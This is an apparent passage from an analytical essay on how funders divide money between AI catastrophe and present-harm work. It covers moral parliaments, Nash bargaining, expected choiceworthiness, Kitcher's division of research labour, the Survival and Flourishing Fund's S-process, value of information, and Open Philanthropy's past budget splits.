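Unlike giving each group of advisers its own $50 million, a moral parliament requires the groups to reach a single decision. Delegates represent moral views in proportion to the funder's credence in each, and the funder acts on their decision. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with Toby Ord and published a short, informal sketch in 2009. Newberry and Ord wrote the first formal account in 2021.

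### How the delegates vote

With ordinary majority voting, a view with 51 of the 100 delegates would win every time. Newberry and Ord therefore propose proportional chances voting, in which an option that gets 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of being chosen. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on different motions or propose compromises. The majority has a reason to bargain even with ten dissenters, because their votes could give an option it strongly opposes a 10% chance of being chosen.

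In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner named Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pie |
| Vertebrates matter too, but clams don't | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals matter, including clams | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

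If nobody bargains and the last group divides its votes evenly, the pie has a 40% chance of winning, the linguine 40% and the curry 20%. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, so they have good reason to offer the other forty a deal. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

That prediction is doubtful if dinner is the only item on the agenda. The curry is the last choice of the 40 human-welfare delegates, and the 30 vertebrate delegates also prefer the linguine. These two groups and the anti-pork delegates could agree on the linguine, leaving only ten delegates unhappy. To get the curry, those ten would probably need something to trade, such as their votes on another motion.

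A lottery can also pick an option that almost everyone rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. Real delegates, unlike imaginary ones, would discover this after a vote or two. The method also works only if the delegates reach a deal. Without one, the two groups of experts in the running example would tie if each had 50 delegates, and the 10% group would get its preferred budget in full if it had 51.

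### The Nash bargaining formula

Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. With two views, it selects the option *a* that maximises:

[u₁(a) − u₁(d)]^c₁ × [u₂(a) − u₂(d)]^c₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are how good an outcome is according to each view, and c₁ and c₂ are the funder's credences in the two views. The disagreement point, d, is what happens if the bargaining fails. Each bracket is one side's gain from a deal, and neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than d. Splitting a view into two identical copies with half the credence each doesn't change the result, so nobody can gain influence by listing the same view twice.

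When a union bargains with an employer, the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree, might be a strike. Imaginary delegates have no equivalent, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a lottery over which view gets its way, the worst available outcome for each view, and doing nothing.

Suppose the fallback in the running example is a coin toss to decide which group's preferred budget the funder adopts. The 10% group wants $91 million for catastrophe work and the 0.1% group wants $9 million. The table shows the total good each group expects, with the whole budget counted as 1. It uses natural logarithms. Using base 2 would make every figure 1.44 times as large but would not affect the bargain.

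| Budget | 10% group | 0.1% group |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own favourite | −3.35 | −0.34 |
| The other group's favourite | −24.07 | −2.41 |
| Coin toss between the two | −13.71 | −1.37 |
| Equal split | −7.62 | −0.76 |

Both groups prefer the equal split to the coin toss. It is also the Nash solution, as a comparison with a 60% share for catastrophe work illustrates:

equal split: 6.09 × 0.61 = 3.7

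60% share: 7.69 × 0.40 = 3.1

Leaving out the exponents doesn't change which budget is best, because the credences are equal. If the funder gave the 10% group 70% of the weight, both in the formula and in the fallback lottery, catastrophe work would get about $69 million.

Other fallbacks give very different results. Suppose the funder spent $20 million on catastrophe work last year and will repeat that budget if the groups can't agree. Any change would make one group worse off, so they would renew last year's budget. The same is true of any fallback that gives catastrophe work between $9 million and $91 million. Making no grants doesn't work as a fallback here, because with logarithmic returns it is infinitely bad.

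The fallback if bargaining breaks down can even let a view with 1% credence win. This could happen if a breakdown were a thousand times as bad as giving in by the 99% view's standards, but little worse than losing by the 1% view's standards. The 99% view's representative would then have a strong reason to give in. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that Nash bargaining is somewhat less vulnerable to fanaticism than maximising expected value across moral views, but isn't immune to it.

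### What the formula leaves out

In the table, every figure for the 10% group is ten times the corresponding figure for the 0.1% group. Both groups measure good in the same units, so this is a real difference in what they think is at stake. However, it does not affect the Nash solution, because multiplying one side's figures by ten multiplies every possible product by ten, and the same option still has the highest product.

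Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this a virtue, because a moral view can't gain influence just by declaring everything enormously important. But a funder who trusts the comparison loses a lot of value by ignoring it. Averaging the two groups' totals instead of bargaining would give catastrophe work $83.5 million, the same amount as maximizing expected value with the arithmetic pool.

Changing the stakes ratio for everyone is different, because it changes the budget each group wants. In the next table, the coin toss is still the fallback.

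| Stakes ratio | Catastrophe share by Nash bargaining | By expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 34% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 98% |

At a ratio of 100,000, even the 0.1% group would want to give catastrophe work 99% of the money, so no compromise could give it less. A parliament protects a funder from one view's huge numbers only if some of the other delegates reject those numbers.

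The main alternative to bargaining is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and colleagues use by default. This method scores each option by how strongly each moral view favours it, then averages the scores, weighted by credence in each view. Lloyd gives an example with two views held at credences of 51% and 49%. One option scores 10 on the first view and −10 on the second, another scores −10 and 10, and a third scores 9 on both. Their averages are 0.2, −0.2 and 9, so the third option is best under this rule. Following only the more credible view would lead to the first option, which is terrible on the other view.

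MacAskill and Ord defend the rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) for cases where all the views measure choiceworthiness on comparable scales. The two groups of experts do.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss first normalising views that lack a common scale. Variance normalisation rescales each view's scores to have the same variance across the options, to give the views equal influence. If the options in the running example are spread evenly between the two groups' favourites, this multiplies the 0.1% group's figures by ten. The result is again an equal split, because normalisation has removed the difference in stakes that the funder knew about.

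The result also depends on which options the funder includes. If the funder rules out giving catastrophe work less than half the money and equalises the range of each group's scores, a simpler kind of normalisation, catastrophe work's share rises from 50% to 74%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options that are worse for everyone, so that adding a hopeless grant proposal can't change the answer. This wouldn't help here, because the excluded budgets that give catastrophe work between 9% and 50% are all reasonable compromises.

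### Bargaining over one decision or all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection to Nash bargaining is that the result depends on how many decisions the delegates consider together. They imagine Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to work on extinction risk or to homeless people. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score and the second is the common-sense score.

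| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Fund help for homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, neither side has anything to offer the other, and Jenny should toss a coin for each choice. If they bargain over both choices together, each side concedes the choice that matters less to it. Jenny then lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, a combination that both views score at 9.

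Newberry and Ord's parliament has a similar problem. Suppose the delegates are split equally among three views, which rank three grants A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A funder that held separate votes could therefore keep changing its mind, or make a series of choices that is worse, according to every view, than another series. Deciding everything in one vote would prevent this, but nobody can plan a lifetime of decisions at once.

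Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the delegates should bargain over all the plans the decision-maker can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should. This is a good answer for a foundation that approves its whole annual budget at one meeting. But the same board could also adopt a ten-year plan, and trades across all ten years might produce a different first-year budget.

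### Proportional splitting and the cases against it

Kaczmarek and colleagues want to preserve the intuition behind Lloyd's banker, who divides her donations in proportion to her 60% and 40% credences in two moral views. Expected choiceworthiness rarely gives this result. Suppose each view thinks its favourite charity does five times as much good per dollar as the other's, and returns don't diminish. Moving one percentage point of the money to the 60% view's charity changes expected choiceworthiness by:

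0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = +0.8

Every further point adds the same amount, so all the money should go to that charity.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe cases where proportional splitting fails. In one, a donor has equal credence in a view that favours creating happy people and a view on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects cancel out, whereas malaria nets would do some good on either view. The AI equivalent would be to pay one group to lobby for a bill and another to lobby against it.

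In their second case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another as the water rises. On one view we should use the bricks to block the first shaft and save the giraffes, while on the other we should block the second and save the canaries. Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal, and leaving both shafts open would save six giraffes and twelve canaries.

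The third is a version of the trolley problem in which you can save two strangers only by pushing a man called George in front of a runaway trolley. You have 10% credence in a view that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it, and you can't divide the act between the two views in proportion to your credences.

Their solution, Moral Marketplace Theory, treats each view as the owner of its share of the money. The owners can sign contracts that benefit both. If they fail to agree, each spends its own share, so proportional splitting is the disagreement point. The fertility and contraction owners would both sign a contract to buy malaria nets, which each scores at 3 instead of 0. An agreement to fund the $10 million incident-reporting system, which no AI programme would pay for alone, would be the same kind of contract.

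When a choice can't be divided, each view gets a chance of deciding it by lottery instead of a share of the money. In the mineshaft case, both owners agree to leave the shafts open because they prefer that to tossing a coin over which one to block. No such deal is available in George's case, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether this is acceptable, with one finding randomising plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive". They offer a second version of the theory in which you do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so George is not pushed.

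Lloyd's property rights theory is an earlier version of the same idea. In his example, health spending has diminishing returns on a health view with 60% credence, while spending on future generations doesn't on a rival view. On the health view, 36% of the money for certain is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, so Nash bargaining with a lottery as the fallback gives that view only half. Lloyd sees no reason for a view to get less money because it is risk-averse, so he prefers ownership to a lottery, since ownership guarantees the health view 60%.

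If each group of experts in the running example owned $50 million and could see what the other was spending, catastrophe work would again get $50 million. Any other split would be worse for one of the groups, so they would not both agree to a contract that changed it.

### Using these methods for disagreements about facts

Philosophers designed all these methods for moral uncertainty. Besides the problem of comparing scales and the failure of moral errors to even out, Lloyd gives another reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty. How to deal with factual uncertainty is itself a moral question. If moral uncertainty worked the same way, someone unsure whether to be cautious about risks would also be unsure how cautious to be about that uncertainty, and so on without end. This explains why a rule for moral uncertainty might differ from expected value, but it gives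 no reason to abandon expected value when forecasters disagree.

The two groups of experts have a common scale, so the best argument for bargaining, that the parties lack one, does not apply. Nash bargaining would discard the comparison between the two groups' losses, which is the information the funder most needs.

Bargaining also has a danger that is specific to factual disagreements. Suppose the two groups own $50 million each and disagree about whether a company will release a certain model by June, which has no bearing on the risk of catastrophe. Each group is 90% sure it is right, so they bet their whole budgets on the answer. The 10% group expects the bet to give:

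0.9 × (−3.35) + 0.1 × (−24.07) = −5.42

This is better than the −7.62 it expects from an equal split. The 0.1% group expects −0.54 instead of −0.76, so both groups sign. But a funder who thinks the release is equally likely to go either way would see the deal as a 50% chance of giving catastrophe work $91 million and a 50% chance of giving it $9 million. Both groups had rejected that same gamble in favour of an equal split. Their agreement is another case of what Mongin called spurious unanimity.

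Lloyd's delegates would hardly ever make such a bet, because they mostly share the decision-maker's beliefs about facts and differ in their values. The same is true of the delegates in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version. Rival forecasters disagree about the facts, so a funder that fills a parliament with them loses this protection against such bets.

Bargaining makes more sense if the delegates are real people with a right to the money. Suppose two donors with different forecasts each put $50 million into a joint fund. Neither has to accept the other's probability. If the talks fail, each can take their money back, so the disagreement point is already fixed and a philosopher doesn't have to choose one. An equal split would be fair, although neither donor thinks it does the most good. Ord has used the term "moral trade" for similar deals between people who disagree about morality.

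Paid advisers, by contrast, provide information, and the funder doesn't need their consent, so it has no reason to give each of them a share of the budget. Members of a foundation's board are somewhere in between, since they have votes but are supposed to use them for the foundation's purposes. They may accept a bargain to avoid deadlock, which is a good practical reason but doesn't make the resulting budget a better estimate of the right split.

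Real people can also lie about what they believe. With the coin toss as the fallback, the 10% group could add about $5.5 million to the budget for catastrophe work by claiming to believe 20%. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates are honest, though they note that most voting systems reward people for misrepresenting their preferences. Real advisers, however, can show each other their evidence and change their minds before voting.

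### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has built an online Moral Parliament Tool that lets people compare many of these rules. A user first chooses some worldviews and gives each a number of delegates. The tool describes each worldview by how much importance it gives to:

- different beneficiaries, such as humans, chickens or shrimp
- people alive now and people who may exist later
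- creating good things and preventing bad ones
- pleasure, flourishing and justice
- avoiding risk

The user then selects from 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which is how much good its success would do in the eyes of someone who cares about all its effects, and chances of failing, backfiring or succeeding spectacularly. The tool calculates each project's value under each worldview and divides the money by the method the user chooses. By default, it assumes diminishing returns.

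To see how much the method matters, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community as a moral parliament, using a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents called themselves utilitarians. The parliament divided money among three projects on global health, three on animal welfare and three on global catastrophic risks, including one on AI.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most delegates | Mostly catastrophic risks |
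| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | AI and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread widely, with little for standard global health projects |
| Separate budgets or Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

The delegates and projects were the same each time. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, Rethink Priorities adds that the method may matter more than the moral theories, particularly for someone who gives a little credence to each of many theories. It also says that small changes to the list of projects can radically change the result.

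The results also depend heavily on factual assumptions. One project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to help pass safety laws. At its default scale, it does badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. Increasing the scale tenfold makes it a favourite under the first two but not under approval voting. Nash bargaining responds because the change moves the project up many worldviews' own rankings, much as a higher stakes ratio changed what both groups of experts wanted. The change doesn't affect worldviews that count only people alive today, since they give no weight to the future people the project might benefit.

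In the original tool, all delegates use the same estimates of each project's scale and chance of success. A user who is unsure whether the risk from AI is 10% or 0.1% therefore has to change the project's numbers and run the parliament again. This keeps the factual question separate from the moral one, so the user can easily see how much of the budget depends on each.

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May to distribute donors' money, uses worldviews that combine moral commitments with beliefs about facts. At launch, for instance, a worldview that put the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe at 20% would have lowered its scores for funds unrelated to AI risk by 20%. A method designed for compromises between moral views can therefore increase or reduce a forecast's influence.

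According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the fund now runs six allocation methods and averages their results, weighted by its credence in each method. If the funder in the running example averaged Nash bargaining and expected value with equal weights, catastrophe work would get about $67 million. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but the funder still has to choose the weights, and disagreement between two methods isn't a reason to weight them equally. When advisers share a scale and differ only about a probability, expected value deserves much more than half the weight.

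## Allowing for other funders and for what can be learned

The running example has so far assumed that one funder controls the whole $100 million. Most real funders control only part of a field's money, and the right split for the field can be wrong for a single funder.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and others have already committed $90 million. The funder accepts the arithmetic pool of 5.05%, so it wants catastrophe work to get 83.5% of the combined $100 million. It should choose grants that bring the total as close to that share as possible, even if most or all of its own money goes to one side.

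| Others give catastrophe work | Others give present-harm work | Funder should give catastrophe work | Funder should give present-harm work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million | $45 million | $10 million | $0 |
| $80 million | $10 million | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |
| $88 million | $2 million | $0 | $10 million |

In the last row, a funder that gave 83.5% of its own money to catastrophe work would lose about one unit of good, which is as much as the field gains by doubling its spending on present harms.

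A small funder can also manage with a rougher estimate of p. If the other funders have split their money equally, a small funder should give everything to catastrophe work at any p above 1.22% and everything to present-harm work at any p below 0.82%. Two advisers who put p at 2% and 10% would then recommend the same budget.

All this assumes that the other funders don't react. Suppose the $90 million belongs to one large funder that also wants 83.5% of the total to go to catastrophe work and sets its budget last. If the small funder gives its $10 million to catastrophe work, the large one adds $73.5 million and gives $16.5 million to present harms. If the small funder gives to present harms, the large one adds only $6.5 million there and puts $83.5 million into catastrophe work. The totals are the same either way, so the small funder's choice makes no difference. To change anything, it would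 have to pay for projects that the large funder would never support.

Funders with opposed views can completely undo each other's choices. Suppose one funder believes the probability of catastrophe is 10%, another believes it is 0.1%, and each starts by splitting $50 million equally between catastrophe work and present-harm work. When the first moves $10 million into catastrophe work, the second moves $10 million out. They continue until one funds only catastrophe work and the other only present-harm work, with the field still split 50–50. If each spent $2 million on closing a programme, both kinds of work would end up with $48 million, which both funders would consider worse than where they started. They could agree to leave their programmes alone, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

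The result of this contest depends on which funder has more money. If the funder with the 10% estimate had $70 million and the other had $30 million, catastrophe work would get $70 million, even if the first funder raised its estimate to 20%.

Some grant evaluators already allow for what others will fund. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) praised the AI testing group METR but wanted to save most of his money for projects that would struggle to find another donor. He also gave low priority to programmes that train new researchers, partly because he expected his fellow evaluators to favour them. This is sensible as long as somebody checks that the obvious projects do get funded, because they would get nothing if every evaluator left them to the others.

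### Why researchers shouldn't all back the likeliest approach

Researchers choosing what to work on face a similar problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

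Kitcher lets a method's chance of success depend on the number of people using it, n:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on X-rays is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models.

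| How the chemists choose | On X-rays | On models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the likelier method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| They divide in the best way | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

In the last row, the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some leave X-rays because too many people would share the chance of winning. Kitcher argues that ambition can bring a community closer to the best division than a pure concern for the truth. But with the same figures and fewer than 15 chemists, dividing isn't worthwhile, and all of them should use X-rays.

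Prize-seekers may also all stay on one method when the alternative needs a critical mass. Suppose each method reaches its full chance of success with 30 people but achieves very little with one or two, which Kitcher models with an S-shaped curve. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who left to build models alone would have a 0.1% chance. If ten left together, each would have a 0.8% chance, and the community's chance of finding the structure would rise from 60% to 68%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a team of ten on a neglected approach instead of spreading ten people across popular ones.

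Michael Strevens later built a related model around the rule that the first discoverer gets the credit. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg questioned how much both models depend on scientists knowing what everyone else is doing and how likely each method is to succeed. Kitcher had admitted that it was an idealisation to assume scientists know those chances precisely.

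Weisberg describes an alternative in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, where each research approach is a point on a landscape. The height of a point represents how much can be learned there, and scientists discover the heights only by exploring. In his simulations with Muldoon, "mavericks" who avoided other people's paths did well. Jason McKenzie Alexander and colleagues later found errors in that work and argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy.

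The case for mavericks is therefore shaky, but the simpler point about crowding depends only on diminishing returns. If 90 chemists use X-rays and 10 build models, the next chemist adds about 27 times as much by building models, although that method is only half as likely to work. Someone choosing a research topic should consider both how promising it looks and how many people already work on it. She can reasonably pursue an idea she expects to fail. Kitcher's example is continental drift, which a few geologists kept developing in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out.

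Kitcher's two methods aim at the same answer, whereas present-harm work and catastrophe work have different aims. His argument is therefore more useful for dividing people within each body of work, for example between interpretability and ways of containing a model that can't be trusted. Ambition may also help less in catastrophe work, because it may never be clear who prevented a catastrophe, whereas a chemist who finds a structure can prove it. Grants can partly make up for this lack of credit, since *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* lists them among the signals scientists respond to when they divide up a field without a central plan.

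### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, uses a procedure that lets several evaluators disagree and still spend one budget. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls it the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works roughly as follows:

1. Organisations apply. People whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust can make small early "speculation grants", and almost every project that reaches the main round has received one.
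2. Tallinn chooses the evaluators, called recommenders. They read the applications, question some applicants and discuss their disagreements.
3. For each project, every recommender draws a curve showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the grant grows.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar.
5. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn. Each gives the next $1,000 to the project where they think it would do the most good, given what the project has already received, until their money runs out.
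6. Tallinn looks at the results and can change the final amounts.

Suppose the funder in the running example appointed one recommender from each group of experts and trusted them equally. The 10% recommender would give every $1,000 to catastrophe work and the 0.1% recommender would give every $1,000 to present-harm work, so each would get $50 million. If the funder instead trusted the 10% recommender with $70 million, catastrophe work would get that amount. The algorithm uses only the order in which each recommender ranks the next dollars, so the 10% group's belief that far more is at stake does not affect the split.

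The fund also adds a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. Averaging the two groups' original weights would give catastrophe work 83.5%. But if equal influence means first rescaling each group's weights to the same total, the result would also be an equal split.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) warns that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but this doesn't stop it. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute stayed on the list although more than one recommender disowned its grant.

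This is a good way to find unusual research that most experts would reject, but it is riskier for projects that could do harm. If twelve recommenders each had an independent 5% chance of loving a harmful project, there would be a 46% chance that at least one did. Discussion should lower that figure, since colleagues can talk a recommender out of a mistake. Colleagues can't veto the grant, but Tallinn can still cut it when he settles the final amounts.

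Applicants learned to exploit the curves. Until recently, a recommender described each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how the curve bent in between. Suppose the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line from 10 to zero. After $50,000, that value is 5 for a project that could use at most $100,000, but 9 for one that could use $500,000. A large request therefore made even the first $50,000 easier to get.

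Zvi had pointed this out after the 2021 round, and in 2024 he found many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent. By then recommenders could build curves from several straight lines, which let them value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing. He marked down requests that seemed inflated, but still guessed that asking for more paid off on average.

Recommenders can game the process too, by hiding their enthusiasm for a project that somebody else will fund. Funders share costs on *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that started in 2026 and builds on the same software. According to its announcement, if one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000. With equal budgets, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the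 first funder pretended not to care about the project, the second would pay the whole $150,000.

The platform does address the problem of funders reacting to each other. When one changes its budget, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved their final grants. Ensuring honesty is harder. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) describes a mostly social safeguard, in which the older fund's evaluators agree not to game the system and the fund excludes people who try.

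The choice of evaluators probably matters more than any of these tricks. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran three panels, each of which could consider every eligible application. The six people on the main panel recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the three on the panel concerned with freedom recommended $1,561,000. Part of the difference may come from which panel paid first, since a project that one panel has funded is worth less to the next. Still, the fund appoints new recommenders for each round, so an applicant's funding can change a great deal from year to year.

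Evaluators also tend to favour people they know. Zvi had well over 100 applications to assess in 2024 and rarely had time for more than an hour on the phone, even with the most serious candidates. He was most confident when someone he trusted worked on a project or vouched for it, and he admitted that this put outsiders at a disadvantage. A funder using the process could reduce this bias by choosing recommenders from different professional circles. In the running example, that would mean including people who study present harms as well as forecasters who disagree about catastrophe.

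### What it is worth to learn which group is right

A funder can also spend money on finding out which group of experts is right. Suppose it controls the whole $100 million again and thinks 10% and 0.1% are equally likely to be the true figure. Without more information, it should use 5.05% and give catastrophe work 83.5%. If it knew the answer, it would give catastrophe work either 91% or 9%. With the whole budget counted as 1 and logarithms to base 2, the expected totals are:

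without the answer: −3.913

with the answer: (−4.834 − 0.483) / 2 = −2.659

The answer is therefore worth 1.254 units of good. To convert this into money, let f be the fraction of the budget that the funder pays for it. Losing that fraction shrinks both bodies of work, whose weights add up to 6.05 on average, so the funder breaks even when:

1.254 + 6.05 × log₂(1 − f) = 0

f = 13.4%

The funder should pay up to $13.4 million of one year's budget for an answer that is certain to be correct. If the answer stayed useful for ten years, the funder could pay that much in each of those years.

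Real research gives less certain answers. If a study had an 80% chance of pointing to the right group, its value would fall from 13.4% of the budget to 2.8%. Even the best forecasting questions from the 2023 collaboration would be worth even less than that. Forecasters' track records can't settle the matter either. So a funder should be suspicious of a proposal to spend 10% of the budget on one more survey.

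A small funder has less reason to pay for an answer. The funder in the earlier example, with $10 million in a field where others have split $90 million equally, should pay at most about $0.9 million, because the answer can change only where its own money goes. If that funder could persuade the others to follow the evidence, the answer would be worth much more. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders* finds that such research can sometimes do more good than paying directly for highly effective programmes, even if it influences other funders for a year or less. Funders could also share the cost, since they can all use the same result.

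The research can also address questions other than p. In 2018 Open Philanthropy said it was open to spending significant sums on studying the merits of the worldviews behind its budgets. In the running example, a study of whether safety research on today's models carries over to much more capable ones would help estimate the stakes ratio, and might give clearer results than another attempt to forecast extinction.

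### Reserves, staff and gradual changes

A funder that expects to know more next year can save some of this year's money. Suppose it has $100 million in each of two years, will learn the true p after the first, and cares only about the total that each body of work receives. Over the two years, the 10% group would want $182 million for catastrophe work and $18 million for present-harm work, and the 0.1% group would want the reverse. The funder can spend $18 million on each in the first year, save the other $64 million, and still reach either group's preferred totals in the second.

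Saving makes less sense for work whose returns start afresh each year, such as helping people whom an algorithm has just denied benefits. If those returns are logarithmic, learning p would improve next year's split but wouldn't make an extra dollar next year more valuable on average, so the funder would have no reason to save.

Waiting also loses time that later funding can't restore. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for a wave of new donors, who will need organisations that can use their money well. During a 2021 grant round, Zvi was comfortable leaving money for later, but by another round in 2024 he thought donors should spend much more aggressively because AI was moving so fast.

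A reserve is of little use without people who can spend it well. Coefficient Giving says that staff time, rather than money, limits its impact most. It has responded by hiring and by simplifying approvals, so that a typical grant needs the agreement of only the investigator and one other person. A funder that gives little to work on catastrophic risk today could still employ one or two specialists who would know the field if the evidence changed. Open Philanthropy gave the same reason in 2018 for keeping staff in several causes.

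The funder also has to decide how fast to change course. Suppose new evidence lowers its estimate from 5.05% to 1.04%, so that the ideal budget for catastrophe work falls from $84 million to $51 million. Cutting $33 million at once would close laboratories that the funder might want back a year later. The funder could instead cut the budget by a third of the remaining gap each year, to $73 million, then $66 million, then $61 million. If the new estimate is right, cutting gradually loses about 0.3 units of good in the first year and less after that. If the estimate fell only because of who happened to answer a survey, cutting gradually will have done much less damage than cutting everything at once.

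Changing the budget gradually is a bad idea when the danger may arrive before the change is complete. A sensible compromise is to adjust it slowly in response to surveys, whose results depend heavily on wording, and quickly in response to direct evidence, such as a test showing that a model can evade its controls.

### Early work and late work

The timing of a danger affects which kind of work to fund as well as how much. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people see the distant future less clearly, so someone who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong solution, or do something that others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

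Other work is more valuable when done early. Ord's examples are changing a movement's direction before it goes far the wrong way, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting people who will recruit others. An hour spent on recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. He also mentions research that has to happen in a fixed order, but is less sure how early it needs to start.

In 2014 Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 years away, so he favoured recruitment and general preparation for the next decade. Many experts now think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. If they are right, his reasoning supports direct research instead, since a student who needs six years of training may finish too late.

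An uncertain date calls for some of both. Suppose the danger will come either in 3 years or in 15. A dollar of direct research now does 1 unit of good if it comes soon but 0.1 if it comes late, and a dollar of training does nothing if it comes soon and 1 unit if it comes late. (These figures are invented, apart from Ord's factor of ten.) If q is the probability that it comes soon, the two are equally good when:

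q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q

q = 47%

The next dollar should go to direct research if q is above 47%, and to training if it is below. With diminishing returns, the funder would pay for both and shift money between them as q changed. Coefficient Giving does something similar. One of its AI teams plans only for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others spread their work across different possible dates.

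Research on whether 10% or 0.1% is right should be part of the early work. Ord's rule has an exception for specialist research that shows whether a risk is credible, because the results can redirect all later work.

### Signs that a split has gone wrong

A funder can't observe the true p, but it can watch for problems in how it sets its budget:

- The split has stayed the same for years while the advisers' forecasts moved a long way, or it jumps after every survey.
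- Nobody on the staff knows what the other large funders in the field support.
- Two funders have each turned down a project that both liked, because each expected the other to pay.
- A different panel of evaluators, given the same applications, would choose almost entirely different grants.
- Applicants' requests keep growing faster than their plans.
- The funder keeps paying for forecasts and evaluations, but no one can name a grant that they changed.
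- The reserve grows every year although the staff say that time is short.
- Each programme's staff always find that their own problem has become more urgent.
- None of the advisers can say what evidence would make them change their probability.

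## How funders have divided their money

No large funder of AI research appears to publish a probability of catastrophe and derive its budget from it. Funders publish sums, a few budget shares and their reasons, so the only way to find out what rule they follow is to compare these over several years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has the longest record. Its choices also matter most, because it gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on how concentrated AI safety funding has become.

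### What Open Philanthropy expected in 2018

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for long-termist work, such as reducing global catastrophic risks. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations. It also wanted to give at least $50 million a year to policy work and another $50 million to scientific research for about five years, and it left the share for farm animals open. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of the money, would make the final decision.

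In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported 2018 grants of well over $100 million for six programmes, including AI risk, criminal justice and farm animals, and about $70 million more for charities that GiveWell recommended or was helping to develop. The GiveWell charities may have received as much as two-fifths of the total, about four times the expected 10%.

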